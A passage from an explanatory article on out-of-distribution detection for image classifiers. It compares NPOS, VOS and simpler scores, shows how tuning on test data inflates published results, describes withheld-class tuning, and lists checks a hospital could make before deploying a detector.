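| VOS | 88.65 | 95.69 | 90.86 |
| VOS+ | – | 96.77 | 91.19 |
| NPOS | 93.93 | 98.74 | 91.22 |

On 100 classes, NPOS beat energy by almost ten points with the ResNet but by less than four with CLIP, because there was less room to improve. On 1,000 classes, NPOS and VOS+ were almost equal, and the distance-based KNN score, which uses no outliers, did slightly better than VOS. An even simpler method, which compares each image with the class names and needs no fine-tuning, did about as well as VOS, scoring 95.76% on 100 classes and 90.62% on 1,000.

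These results suggest that the choice between feature-space outliers and outlier images may matter less when the features are already good, though they don't compare the two. They also can't be compared with the Dream-OOD results. Both papers call their data ImageNet-100, but each randomly selected its own 100 classes. With a ResNet trained from scratch, NPOS beat VOS by five points on one selection and lost by one point on the other, where the network was also smaller.

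### Choosing settings without seeing the test

Anyone who trains a detector has to choose the type of outlier, the margins or loss weight, and the threshold. Setting the threshold requires only familiar images. With 1,000 validation images, for example, the operator can set it so that the detector flags the 50 least familiar. The other choices depend on what the foreign inputs will look like, which nobody knows in advance.

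Choosing settings while looking at the test data can make a method seem much better than it is. In Tao and colleagues' ablation on CLIP, NPOS had an FPR95 of 19.26% with 600 candidate outliers per boundary vector, 5.76% with 1,000 (the published setting) and 10.59% with 1,400. With 600, NPOS would have done no better than VOS, which had 19.16%. The published queue size, temperature and starting epoch also had the lowest FPR95 in their ablations. Over five repeated runs, NPOS averaged 7.43%, which is still far better than VOS but worse than the headline 5.76%.

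Tuning VOS on speckled images was safer because it didn't use the real test images. But the best setting for noisy images of familiar objects may not be the best for clear images of unfamiliar ones.

Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, tuned several post-hoc detectors on each of OpenOOD's predefined tuning sets in turn and found that the choice of set could change FPR95 enough to alter the detectors' ranking. The benchmark normally uses part of Tiny ImageNet to tune detectors for CIFAR, and part of OpenImage-O for ImageNet. Both collections also supply test images, so the published scores may be optimistic. *Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors for Open-Set RF Fingerprinting* (2026), which deals with recognizing radio transmitters, also warns that such tuning data may be unrealistic in practice.

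### Withheld classes as a substitute

Mondal and colleagues' remedy is to withhold some of the training classes and use them as OOD data for a network trained on the rest. For CIFAR-10, they withheld between one and five of the ten classes, with ten random selections for each number, and so trained 50 networks. They searched for the detector settings with the best average AUROC across networks, and used fresh samples of the data to decide how many classes to withhold. They then applied the chosen settings to the original classifier, trained on all ten classes.

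Tuning on withheld classes, compared with tuning on Gaussian noise images or on training images with small adversarial changes, helped most with detectors that have many settings. PLF, for example, uses seven settings to reshape the feature values. On a CIFAR-100 classifier tested with handwritten digits, its AUROC was 51.75% when tuned on noise, 76.61% when tuned on adversarial images and 78.71% when tuned on withheld classes. Results were mixed for detectors with one setting. ReAct on an ImageNet ResNet-50 did best when tuned on noise for four of the five test collections.

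The table compares withheld classes with OpenOOD's own tuning data for the same ResNet-50. Figures are AUROC in percent:

| Detector | Near, benchmark's data | Near, withheld classes | Far, benchmark's data | Far, withheld classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 77.38 | 77.44 | 93.67 | 92.64 |
| ASH | 78.17 | 78.22 | 95.74 | 95.26 |
| KNN | 71.10 | 71.48 | 90.18 | 89.93 |
| PLF | 76.82 | 78.08 | 95.27 | 91.90 |
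| VRA | 77.75 | 75.29 | 94.89 | 91.85 |

Withheld classes improved near-OOD detection for four of the five detectors but worsened far-OOD detection for all five. Far-OOD detection also worsened for all five on the 200-class version of ImageNet. Mondal and colleagues had expected that learning to reject hard, nearby examples would also prepare a detector for distant ones. They describe the overall results as comparable, which is fair for ASH and KNN but less so for PLF and VRA, which lost about three points.

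Part of that loss may reflect an unfair advantage for the benchmark's data, since OpenImage-O is one of the far-OOD test collections. But the medical experiments showed a similar pattern, where a detector could do reasonably well on withheld lesions and still fail on images of knees. Withheld classes are useful for tuning a detector to unseen diseases, but they are a poor test of whether it will flag an X-ray.

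Using this remedy to choose synthetic outliers would also take more computation. Mondal and colleagues studied only post-hoc detectors, so they could try many settings on each trained network. With synthetic outliers, every setting needs its own training run. For the skin-lesion classifier, withholding each of the five diagnoses in turn and comparing three types of outlier would take 15 runs, even with the margins fixed.

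### What to check before deployment

A hospital could easily add a second test for plainly foreign images, using public X-rays, retinal photographs and microscope slides. It should use some of these collections to choose its outliers and keep others for the final test, much as Shah did with apple leaves. For instance, if the hospital chose its outliers using images of knees and retinas, testing on chest X-rays and bowel tissue would give a fairer estimate of performance on new kinds of images.

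Even small collections can reveal a serious failure. If a detector rejects all of 60 randomly chosen knee X-rays, the hospital can be about 95% confident that the detector would accept fewer than 5% of such images. This applies only to knee X-rays from the same source, so the results for each collection should stay separate. Plain black, white and grey images are also worth including.

The outlier-trained detector should also be compared with simpler ones on the same network. Plain energy and a distance score such as KNN need no further training, and in several of the tests above they did as well as a detector trained with synthetic outliers. Changing the classifier's outputs may help too. Shah replaced the softmax with five separate yes-or-no outputs, one for each leaf condition, and the AUROC on cars rose from 48.2% to 75.1% without any outliers in training. Training each candidate several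 times would show whether the candidates differ by more than the variation between runs. On textures, the FPR95 of Outlier Aware Learning had a standard deviation of almost eight points over three runs.

The hospital should set the final threshold on recent images from its own cameras that were not used in training, because training lowers the energy of the images it uses. With only 200 such images, a threshold that appears to accept 95% of familiar images could accept anywhere from about 92% to 98%. The hospital should also count the rejections for each diagnosis. A threshold that rejects 50 of 1,000 familiar images meets the 95% target, but if 20 of those 50 come from the 40 images that show a rare diagnosis, the detector rejects half of the images with that diagnosis.
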